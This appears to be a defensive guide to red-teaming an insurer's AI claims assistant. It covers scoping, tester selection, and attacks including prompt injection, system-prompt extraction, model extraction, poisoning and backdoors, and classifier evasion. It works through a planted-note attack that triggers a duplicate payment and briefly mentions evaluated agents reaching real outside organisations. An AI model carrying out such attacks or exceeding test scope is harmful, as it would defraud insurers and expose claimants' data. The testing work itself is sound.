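Testers should normally work on a copy of the product filled with invented claimants, partly because test prompts go to outside model providers, which may store them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page describes how the company stores inputs and outputs for certain models to detect abuse. Google may log prompts that its classifiers find suspicious and keep them for up to 30 days, although customers can ask to opt out. Such classifiers look for attack prompts, so a provider's reviewers could see a real medical report used in a test. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt, search settings and payment limit as the live product, or the results won't carry over. If testers do come across real data, Microsoft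 has a good rule for its own services, which is to stop at once, report it, delete the data and not share it.

The rules also need spending limits, because the model's output varies and testers must repeat each attack. Testing 50 versions of the hidden instruction with 20 uploads each takes 1,000 runs, and the provider will usually charge for every one. If one run in five succeeded against the live payment system, 200 payments of $1,900 would go out, a total of $380,000. The $2,000 limit would not prevent this, because it applies to each payment separately. The vendor should cap model charges in the provider's account, and testers should keep their traffic moderate, because Microsoft forbids automated testing that generates excessive traffic.

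Tools that act on the world need harmless substitutes. In the test copy, the payment tool can record each request without moving any money, and the letter tool can deliver to an inbox the testers control. A deceptive letter to a real claimant would harm someone who never agreed to take part. If the test runs on Microsoft's cloud, the letter could also break the company's ban on using its services for phishing. If a customer insists on one test of the real payment system, the rules can allow a one-dollar payment to an account the customer owns.

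The testing rules should cover harmful output separately, because the evidence may itself be dangerous or distressing. They should specify who may read it, where testers store it, when they delete it and how much of it appears in the report. They should also prohibit some material altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI both report child sexual abuse material to the authorities when they detect it, and neither lists an exception for testers.

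Stop conditions should be specific enough that a junior tester can apply them without a meeting. For the claims assistant, testing should stop if a real person's file appears, real money moves, the assistant contacts a system that isn't on the target list, or charges reach the cap. Testing should also pause if the provider's abuse team sends a notice. Microsoft advises customers to answer such notices with the written authorisation and a description of the activity in scope, and warns that it may interrupt even a valid test. The rules should also name someone who can switch the assistant off at any hour.

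Written rules bind the people who sign them, but they don't stop software from going out of scope. In 2026, some AI agents under evaluation reached real outside organisations. Those evaluations measured models' ability to hack, so they are poor evidence of what an insurer's claims assistant would do, but they show that the people running a test must enforce its scope by technical means. The test copy should be able to connect only to listed addresses, and its passwords should work nowhere else. An instruction in the system prompt to stay in scope is no substitute, and OWASP doesn't count such a rule as an enforced control. Before the test begins, an engineer should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the copy and confirm that the connection fails. The same precautions apply to any AI agents that the testers use as tools.

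### Who does the testing

The vendor's own staff usually know the product best. They can read the logs, test every new version and talk to the developers the same day. But they work for a company that wants to make the sale. Even if a separate internal team claims to meet NIST's criterion for independence, a buyer could reasonably perceive a conflict of interest.

A hired firm is more independent than the vendor's own staff and may have seen the same mistakes in other companies' products. But the vendor chooses the firm, pays it and agrees the scope, and might hope to see a draft of the report. The firm also wants to be hired again. The insurer can reduce this problem by choosing the firm itself or by asking to receive the report directly from the testers.

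A buyer could assess a tester's skill separately by asking for the evidence that Anthropic's verification programme requires from smaller testing firms. These firms must show that their business registration is at least a year old and that they have two or more testers with certificates in offensive security. They also need public information about their services and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. These documents mainly show conventional skill, so the buyer should also ask for a redacted report on an AI-enabled product and check whether it gives success rates and traces failures to a layer.

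An accredited assessor is a firm that an outside body has checked against a standard. Accreditation gives the buyer some protection against incompetence, and often somewhere to complain, but the vendor may still be paying the assessor. Financial supervisors go further in some tests, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has its own rules on who may carry them out.

Government testers have no commercial interest in the sale, and some know attackers' methods that private firms don't. But they are scarce, and a vendor generally can't book them for a routine product release. They also need permission. Anthropic asks government red teams, like companies' in-house teams, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. A government team might also know very little about insurance and, like any other team, need help from claims specialists.

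### Accreditation for AI testing

CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006 that sets standards for security companies, has two AI accreditations that buyers could easily confuse. One covers firms that use AI in their own penetration tests, and holding it does not show that a firm can test a customer's AI. In its announcement, CREST describes this accreditation as a framework for demonstrating responsible use of AI through independent assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* quotes a CREST representative as saying that the accreditation falls under the body's existing complaints and disciplinary processes, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules. Ten firms were the first to earn it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*.

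The other accreditation is for firms that assess generative AI and language-model systems, which is what the insurer needs. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that both CREST members and non-members can apply. One British firm quoted in the article welcomed the standard and said it intended to seek accreditation, so a good firm may not have it yet. A buyer who made it compulsory now might get few bidders.

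Older accreditations remain useful for the conventional layers. Anthropic accepts CREST, CHECK or recognition as a FedRAMP third-party assessment organisation (3PAO) as proof that a company is a testing firm. CHECK or 3PAO status is good evidence that a firm can find the case-number flaw, but much weaker evidence that it can design a hidden instruction, repeat it enough times and interpret the results.

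California has taken a different approach by creating a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits in September 2026. The journalist Richard Ramos reported that Assembly Bill 1405 creates the registry and Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits that check AI systems against state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the registry bill as chapter 178 of that year's statutes.

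A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined an AI auditor broadly, as a person or company that assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party. It defined a "covered audit" much more narrowly, as an independent third-party audit required by state statute. If the enacted law keeps that wording, a red-team test that the insurer requests for its own reasons would not be a covered audit. The insurer could still look the firm up in the registry, but it should check what the state required of the firm before treating the entry as evidence of skill.

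## The attacks that are tested and how an engagement runs

Once the permissions are signed and the testers chosen, the vendor and the testing firm have to agree which attacks to try on the claims assistant. The repairer's invoice is one of several. An ordinary penetration test would catch much of some of these attacks but almost nothing of others.

### Prompt injection

A claimant might use direct prompt injection to make the assistant pay for an item her policy excludes, or skip the human review of a disputed amount. A single blunt request will probably fail, so she poses as a claims supervisor and works towards the payment over a dozen messages. This can work because the vendor's standing instructions and her messages reach the model as a single text, and language models often struggle to tell the two apart. OWASP advises testers to run single-message and many-message attacks separately,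 since a safeguard that works on the first message may fail by the tenth.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft staff report that the larger models in the company's Phi-3 family were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. Larger models are also better at reading encoded text, so an attacker can try to get an instruction past a filter by encoding it. This doesn't work against a small model that can't read the encoding.

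An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection may never have an account. The repairer is after money, but other attackers want data. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking on anything, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the software-security company Cycode. The claims assistant has the same kind of weakness wherever it reads text that an outsider can write, including the name field of a case record.

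An ordinary penetration test would miss most of this. A tester who types database commands into the chat box learns whether they reach the database. She can correctly record a pass even though someone could still manipulate the model with instructions in ordinary English. The usual defences are filters on incoming text and training by the model provider that teaches the model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. Microsoft's staff accept that these measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output, including any private information in its input. For the claims assistant, the rule about accounts already on file therefore matters more than any filter.

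### Leaked files and excess permissions

An attacker who wants other people's medical reports might target the retrieval step. Many retrieval systems convert each stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This finds passages with similar meaning regardless of who may read them, so the vendor has to add permission checks separately. If the insurer and the federal agency share one index and a check is missing, an insurance employee who asks about flood damage could receive a disaster victim's federal file.

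A penetration tester with two accounts could catch this if the search has its own web address, as she caught the case-number flaw, but she could easily miss it if the search runs only inside the assistant. The standard defence is to filter passages by the user's permissions before they reach the model, and a separate index for each customer is safer still. OWASP adds two checks that teams could easily forget. One is to delete a source document and see whether the index or a cache still returns it. The other is to try to reconstruct the original text from a copy of the stored embeddings, as a thief might.

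Tools make an attack more serious because an attacker who controls the model's output can do whatever the tools permit. For example, the vendor might have connected the assistant to the case system through one account that can open every file and change anyone's bank details, because that was the quickest way to build it. Penetration testers with full knowledge of the system should flag that account, but testers working from outside would probably miss it because, like claimants, they never see it.

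The vendor's best defence is to limit the assistant to the rights of the claimant it is serving, and to send unusual payments to a person for approval. OWASP recommends that testers attack the approval step as well. A claims handler who has approved 150 routine requests in a morning may not read the next one carefully, especially if hidden text has made it look urgent.

### Extraction, poisoning, evasion and cost

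Some attackers want the system prompt, because it may reveal the claim amount that triggers human review. They can ask for it directly, or ask the assistant to translate or summarise everything it has read so far. Penetration testers look for passwords in code and for exposed files, but they don't usually question a chatbot about its instructions. The vendor should assume the prompt will leak, keep passwords out of it and enforce the review threshold in code.

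An attacker can also steal a model more slowly by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training an imitation on them. Copying the hosted language model is mostly the provider's problem, but the vendor might add its own small classifier that uses photographs of damage to pick out claims for the fraud team. A dishonest claimant with a copy of that classifier could privately test which photographs avoid being flagged. An ordinary penetration test would find a model file left on a public server, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the model could be copied through queries. Limiting queries per account slows the copying.

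The effects of poisoning last longer than those of a single malicious invoice because the attacker alters something the product uses repeatedly, such as training data, a shared page of policy wording or a software component. A false statement about flood cover on a shared page would mislead every claimant who asks about it, even if the page contained no instructions. Attackers also target components, and Cycode cites the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations.

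A penetration test can show who can edit the policy pages, and a scan can identify components with known flaws. Neither is likely to reveal a backdoor in a model, because the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The usual defences are tight control over who can edit sources, records of where data and models came from, and regular comparison of the model's answers with a trusted set. That comparison can detect general damage, but it will miss a backdoor if the trusted set doesn't contain the trigger.

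Evasion means crafting an input that a classifier gets wrong, for example a photograph of staged damage that the fraud classifier passes as genuine. OWASP sets out several ways to search for one:

- With the model's internal parameters, testers calculate which small changes to the image will alter the result.
- With only its outputs, they change the image repeatedly and watch the response.
- With a substitute model trained for a similar task, they prepare the image there and try it on the real one.
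- With knowledge of the subject, they guess at changes that might work.

OWASP also asks whether a real attacker could produce the input. An attacker can make few precise changes when a low-resolution camera feeds the system directly, but a claimant who uploads a file controls every pixel. Real attackers may not need that precision. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* cites a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector, mostly through simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. An ordinary penetration test would check the upload's file type and size but miss the deception. The vendor can limit repeated attempts and send a random sample of passed claims to a human investigator.

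Finally, an attacker may want to run up the vendor's bill. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls this "denial of wallet" and notes that a prompt that requests a very long reply can be enough. If an ordinary claim costs the vendor two cents in model charges and a 400-page upload costs $4, 1,000 such uploads cost $4,000. Penetration testers often leave denial-of-service attacks out of scope to protect live systems. When they do check for a limit, they may find one on the number of requests but not on their length. The vendor needs caps on document length, reply length, the number of steps an agent can take and spending per account.

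### What the reference lists are for

Testers use published lists to check that they haven't forgotten a class of attack and to give findings names that other people recognise. Vendors cite the same lists in sales documents, where the differences between the lists are easy to miss.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for describing attacks. It separates attacks on predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier, from attacks on generative AI, then sorts them by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Indirect prompt injection appears under three goals, because hidden text could stop the assistant working, change a payment or leak a file. The document is voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. It also leaves out errors that occur without an attack, such as the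 invented hotel cover. It sets no pass mark, so a vendor that claims to "comply with AI 100-2" has told the insurer very little.

The *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) released in August, sets priorities for developers of products built on language models. According to SC Media, prompt injection comes first, followed by leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs). The other seven entries, in order, are compromised suppliers or components, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled resource use, misinformation, leaks of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings and the stores that hold them, and careless handling of the model's output.

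The new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the ranking still depends partly on expert opinion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first even though OWASP had relatively few recorded cases. Attackers may not use it much yet, or victims may not recognise it. The evidence for excessive agency seems firmer. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

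A separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers agents. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which malicious content redirects an agent to a different task. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that this list, too, was based on real incidents. Other entries include poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in an agent. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces these entries in a framework for financial firms.

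MITRE ATLAS (2026), from the US non-profit MITRE, describes how attackers proceed using 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different points in an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact. Each tactic includes specific techniques, and each technique is labelled by the strength of its evidence. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" techniques as those that have worked in a research or academic setting and "Realized" techniques as those seen in real attacks. A team with ten days could reasonably start with the "Realized" techniques.

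ATLAS also changes quickly, so a test report should state which version the team used. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a move to monthly releases. ATLAS can also help defenders choose which techniques to block first. For example, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find the techniques attackers depend on.

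The repairer's invoice would appear in all four lists under different names.

| List | Main use | Entry for the repairer's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Shared definitions | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), an integrity violation |
| OWASP, language-model applications | Priorities for developers | Prompt injection, ranked first, and excessive agency, ranked third |
| OWASP, agentic applications | Priorities for products that act | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) |
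| MITRE ATLAS | Steps in an attack | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), one step among several |

None of these lists measures how much effort a team put into testing. A team that tried one attack from each OWASP category in one afternoon could truthfully claim to have covered the Top 10.

### Planning an engagement

Suppose the insurer asks for a three-week test by two people. The testers start with a threat model, an account of who might attack the assistant, how and why. OWASP tells testers to list every tool, data source and outside input, and every point where trusted and untrusted material meet. Microsoft's red team starts instead with the harm an attack could do and works back to the routes that lead there. This approach suits a short test because it keeps the team from spending a week on prompts that do little harm.

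The testers and the insurer then agree on goals. Reasonable ones here would be to send money to an account that isn't the claimant's, obtain any part of another claimant's file, and make the assistant promise cover that the policy excludes. They also agree on what counts as a failure, since the insurer may not care about some results. OWASP suggests setting aside attacks whose success the customer would accept, but keeping them in case the product or the customer's tolerance changes. The plan should also specify how thoroughly the team will test each layer. OWASP treats any layer or data source left untested as a finding.

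Before attacking anything, the testers check that the controls work in normal use. For example, a legitimate invoice for $2,500 should trigger the payment limit. If it doesn't, the testers can't judge the attacker's skill from later attacks on the limit.

### Automated probing

The testers spend most of the first week trying a wide range of attacks. They collect known attacks, adapt them to insurance claims and vary the wording, language and format. Testing 80 attacks, with five variations of each and ten runs per variation, takes 4,000 runs, too many to type by hand. The testers send the attacks through the same upload page and filters that claimants use, because results from the model alone wouldn't apply to the product.

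PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft, supplies many of the tools for this. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, it includes sets of prompts, converters that rewrite or encode them, and scorers that rate the replies. It can also use one model to attack another over several messages, revising its approach as it goes. NVIDIA's open-source tool garak works more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. It sends a model ready-made probes for known weaknesses and runs detectors on the replies.

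Both tools are much better at finding problems someone has already described than at detecting unusual problems in a particular product. OWASP similarly warns that evasion tools often rely on published attacks and may miss new ones. Automated scoring is also a weak point. Microsoft's staff found that a model can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where they turned to human experts. An automated scorer might well pass a fluent but wrong explanation of a flood exclusion.

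A scorer that reads only the assistant's replies can also miss the most important result. The assistant might say it can't change a payment while its payment request goes through in the background. OWASP therefore recommends detecting such effects where they occur. For the claims assistant, the testers would check the dummy payment system for any request that names an unfamiliar account.

### The manual attack

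Suppose the automated runs go fairly well for the vendor. The model rarely follows an invoice's instruction to request a payment, and the code blocks the few requests that name a new account. But one tester notices that in about a third of the runs, the assistant copies a sentence from the hidden text into the case summary. The tool scored all of these runs as harmless.

She knows that the retrieval step feeds old summaries back to the model, so she hides a sentence in an invoice that will look like an internal note once it is in the summary. The note says that an earlier payment failed. The next day, a test claimant asks about the progress of her claim. The assistant retrieves the summary, treats the note as part of the insurer's own record and requests a second payment of $640. The code allows the payment because the money is going to the account on file.

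So far the attack only pays the claimant twice. The tester next looks for a way to change the bank account on file and finds one in the ordinary web application. The page for updating bank details has a flaw like the case-number one, so a person logged in to one case can change the account on another. Playing a dishonest repairer who also has a claimant's login, she changes the bank details and waits for the assistant to reissue the payment. The web flaw alone would divert only payments the insurer already owed, but combined with the planted note it lets the attacker create a payment and collect it.

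A penetration tester would probably have found the faulty page, and a model specialist might have found the planted note, but the theft depends on both. Microsoft's red team describes a real operation with a similar structure. The team first used prompt injections in a language scarce in training data to identify internal functions of the product. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote the injections by hand.

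### Evidence, repair and retest

The tester has to record more than for a conventional finding. A screenshot of the second payment proves that it happened once but gives a developer little to work with. The evidence should include the invoice file, the full text that reached the model, the model's reply, the code's decision, the model version and settings, and the number of attempts and successes. The tester should also record the planted summaries and delete them from the test copy afterwards, or they may distort the next test.

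At the debrief, the testers take the developers and the insurer through the attack step by step. This helps mainly because the failure has several causes, each with a different owner. The web team owns the bank-details page, another group decided to feed summaries back to the model, and the provider is responsible for the model's tendency to treat them as true. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This keeps testers from assessing their own fixes, although a good tester will still say which change would stop the attack with the least effort.

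The easiest change here is a permission check on the bank-details page. The vendor should also require a record from the payment system before the assistant can reissue anything, so that a sentence in a summary is no longer enough. It could also filter invoices for suspicious text, but the filter might flag legitimate instructions, such as a request to pay within 30 days into the account shown below. OWASP recommends testing ordinary inputs alongside attacks to make sure that a new defence doesn't block legitimate business.

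In the retest, testers repeat the original attack at least as many times as before. They then vary its wording and route, and run the legitimate invoices again. Microsoft's staff describe alternating attacks and repairs on the Phi-3 models over several rounds, until the models withstood a wide range of attempts. OWASP advises repeating the tests regularly, and at least before deployment. A new model version is an obvious time to retest a product built on a hosted model, even if the vendor's own code hasn't changed.

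### Microsoft's account of 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* covers the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which was set up in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. The team describes each attack in terms of the system, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. That person need not be an attacker; in one case study, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

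The paper draws eight lessons. Two of them are to start from what the system can do and where people will use it, and to try simple attacks before mathematical ones. For example, one image-reading model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers placed the instructions on a picture. Another lesson distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which apply the same questions to every model and so measure only harms already defined. To illustrate a less familiar harm, the team connected a jailbroken model to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam.

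The lessons on automation and human judgement match the experience with PyRIT. Another is that harmful output is common but hard to measure. To look for gender bias in an image generator, for instance, the testers had to run each prompt 50 times and label the pictures by hand. The last two lessons are that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones, and that the work of securing them never ends. Microsoft's staff argue that the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it would earn. By that standard, an attack that takes a week of skilled effort to steal $640 is tolerable, but one that anyone can copy and repeat on a thousand claims is not.

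The paper covers testing methods better than it covers how often flaws occur. Its five case studies are examples that Microsoft chose, and it doesn't report how many serious flaws the team found or how many were in models rather than ordinary software. The work ended in October 2024, so it includes few of the agents that much of ATLAS now covers and that have their own OWASP list.

In one case that matters to buyers of AI-enabled products, the attack didn't depend on any weakness in the AI model. The team examined an application that used generative AI to process video and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video and audio program. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places that the attacker can't reach directly. The testers scanned the application's services, then prepared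 and uploaded a malicious video playlist file. The response contained details of internal resources, and an attacker might have been able to use the flaw to gain higher privileges.

The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. If the claims assistant accepted videos of storm damage, it could easily include FFmpeg too. A conventional scan would probably flag the old version, but a team that only typed prompts could work for weeks without noticing it.

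## What counts as a finding and how it is measured

An attack that works only sometimes is still a finding, but the record must include how often it works. The planted note made the claims assistant pay a test claimant twice. If a developer uploads the same invoice the next morning and nothing happens, that doesn't mean the tester made a mistake, because the second payment did go out. OWASP warns testers not to dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely saw it.

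The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. The rate means little without the conditions, so the record needs at least these entries:

| Entry | The planted note |
|---|---|
| Goal | A second $640 payment on a claim that the insurer has already paid |
| Configuration | Exact model version, model settings, system prompt, search settings, filters and tool permissions, all matching the live product |
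| Attempts | 200, made up of 20 wordings with ten runs each; one attempt is one upload and one later question about the claim |
| Successes | 6 |
| How the tester judged success | The dummy payment system received a second payment request that the code had allowed |
| Consequence in the product | The insurer pays twice; with the faulty bank-details page, the attacker collects the money |

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which two jailbreak methods scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the other generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the two scores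 can't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone, sending 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the model set to vary its output a great deal. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. An insurer that reads "3%" in a report should therefore ask whether 3% of uploads succeed or 3% of attackers who keep uploading eventually succeed.

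### Working the numbers

Six successes in 200 attempts is 3%, but another 200 attempts might easily produce three successes or nine. The report should give a range as well, and the Wilson interval suits low rates. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the planted note, this comes to (0.0396 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0192, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. If testers calculate intervals this way in many tests, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate. The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when successes are rare. With no successes, it gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the attack is impossible.

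A repairer who can submit many invoices cares about his chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 50 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.97^50, or about 22%, which leaves a 78% chance of at least one payment. Replacing the 3% with the ends of its Wilson interval gives a range of 50% to 96%.

Suppose instead that the tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so a rate near 1% remains just plausible. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit after n attempts with no successes is roughly 3 ÷ n, so she would need about 3,000 such attempts to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. Even at a 1% rate, a repairer has an even chance of getting at least one payment after 69 uploads.

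### Why attempts are rarely independent

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The tester's 200 attempts were ten runs each of 20 wordings, and some wordings work much better than others. The six successes could all have come from one wording that worked in six of its ten runs, while the other 19 never worked.

The interval of 1.4% to 6.4% is then too narrow, because runs of the same wording tend to agree. As evidence about what an attacker might write, the test is closer to 20 observations than 200. One of the 20 wordings worked, so the Wilson interval for the share of wordings that work is about 1% to 24%.

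The 78% figure now depends on how the repairer chooses his wording. If he picks one of the 20 wordings at random and uploads it 50 times, his chance of succeeding at least once is about 5%, because he has probably picked one that doesn't work. If he picks a wording at random for each upload, his chance is 78%. If he has learned which wording works, two uploads give him an 84% chance.

The rule of three has the same problem. If the 300 clean attempts were ten runs each of 30 wordings, and runs of the same wording always agreed, the tester would effectively have 30 observations, and her upper limit would be about 10% instead of 1%.

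Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests and found uneven success rates. As they made the model's output more variable, the average chance of success per response stayed near 20% at most settings. But more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose. A buyer worried about persistent attackers would have missed this change by looking only at the average.

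Real attackers also learn from failure, so their later attempts are better than their first. And the tester chose her 20 wordings herself, so they aren't a random sample of what criminals will write, and no formula corrects for that. But she can report the successes for each wording, then run the best one again from scratch. Its first result of six out of ten is probably too high, because she picked it for doing best of the 20.

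### When a machine decides what succeeded

Testers can tell from the payment system's records whether the insurer paid twice. They need judgement to decide whether a summary misleads a claims handler, and with 4,000 runs to read, they usually use an automated judge. The judge may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges from published research to the same replies. On 520 replies from one model, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted 5.0%. The first judge missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the second often flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The two judges also differed on which of two models was easier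 to attack. The hand labels are one person's opinion, but the judges' results conflict even without them.

Buyers are likely to meet the same problem in scanner output. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks from NVIDIA's garak scanner and the models' replies fixed. They replaced only garak's own judges, most of which match text patterns, with a language model. The old and new judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. The researchers relied mainly on another language model to decide which judge was right, so they have stronger evidence that the judges disagree than about which is more accurate.

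*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges were little better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals, so judges should do better over a whole test. But flagged replies are the ones a report counts as successful attacks. An attack that generates thousands of replies and needs only one flag will produce some that the judge flags wrongly. Adding judges may not help, because on some requests the four agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

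Errors can also make a product look safer than it is. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 replies and found that the judge had missed 26 violations and raised ten false alarms. Judges seem to do better when they have evidence of what an agent did. For *SynChain* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 agent runs that a language model had judged from logs and output files. They agreed with it on 96, and the other four were false alarms.

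### Correcting the judge by hand

Testers can correct a judge's figure if they know how often it errs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from medical screening. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that it clears:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

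Suppose a claims specialist reads 300 randomly chosen summaries from the original product and finds that hidden text corrupted 100 of them. The judge flagged 90 of those 100 (90% sensitivity) and cleared 190 of the 200 sound ones (95% specificity). It also flagged the other 10 sound summaries, for a total of 100 flags, so its overall rate is right even though 20 of its labels are wrong.

The vendor then adds a filter, and the judge flags 8% of 4,000 new runs. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%. More than half the flags are now false alarms, because the filter leaves many more sound summaries that the judge can wrongly flag. As the product improves, the raw rate overstates the true rate by a wider margin.

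Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for error in the hand-checked sample. Here it spans zero to 6.7%, even with 4,000 runs, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from having checked only 200 sound summaries. If the specialist checked 1,000 sound ones and the judge again cleared 95%, the interval would narrow to about 1.6% to 5.4%. When successes are rare, she should spend most of her time checking sound summaries.

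The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new runs. A filter may change how summaries read, so she should check some new ones too. Comparisons between products rely on the same assumption. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports 46% for the first system because it misses more cases than it wrongly counts, and 60% for the second because it wrongly counts more than it misses.

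The specialist also makes mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how errors in human labels carry over into the estimate of the judge's accuracy. Having a second person independently label part of the sample would at least reveal where the two labelers disagree.

### Scoring severity

CVSS fits AI-enabled products best when an attack on the model ends in an ordinary security failure. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies it this way to a clinical assistant, using comparable published vulnerabilities to help score prompt-injection routes.

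The repairer's first invoice, scored before the vendor blocked payments to unfamiliar accounts, can be scored the same way. He attacks over the internet (0.85), with no special conditions (0.77) and no account (0.85), but he needs a claimant to upload the file (0.62). These four values are the same as those for the case-number flaw, in a different order. If the scorer rates the effect on payments as high, the score is again 6.5 (medium).

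"No special conditions" is the doubtful entry. Version 3.1 allows only low or high complexity. A scorer might choose high because the attack usually fails, or low because the repairer can try again. Choosing high lowers the score to 5.3. Neither choice records the success rate, so an attack that works 3% of the time can score the same as one that works 60% of the time.

CVSS can also miss differences between deployments. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that an insider threat gets the same severity whether a company runs the model itself or has a third party run it. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, the packages that exposed data had a mean CVSS 4.0 score of 1.84, although a language model acting as judge rated them suspicious. The judge could be wrong, but a package that tells an agent to send files elsewhere deserves more attention than a finding scored 1.84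 would normally get.

Microsoft publishes its own severity scale for AI, first announced in August 2023. It rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains. It rates an attack "Critical" if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and "Important" if the user must click or otherwise take part. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether such a report is in scope for investigation.

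Applied to the claims assistant, the two scales can diverge sharply:

| Case | CVSS 3.1 Base score | Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text redirects a payment | 6.5, or 5.3 with high complexity | Important, if uploading the invoice counts as taking part |
| A claimant copies the confidential fraud classifier through queries | 6.5, if the scorer treats it as a full loss of confidentiality | Critical |
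| A claimant extracts the system prompt | 4.3, if the scorer treats it as a limited loss of confidentiality | Not a vulnerability |
| A jailbreak produces abuse that only its author sees | 0 | Content issue, without a severity |

Microsoft wrote the scale for reports about its own products, so a vendor that borrows it should check that the categories suit its business. For example, an insurer whose system prompt contains its review threshold may reasonably care more about the third row than Microsoft does.

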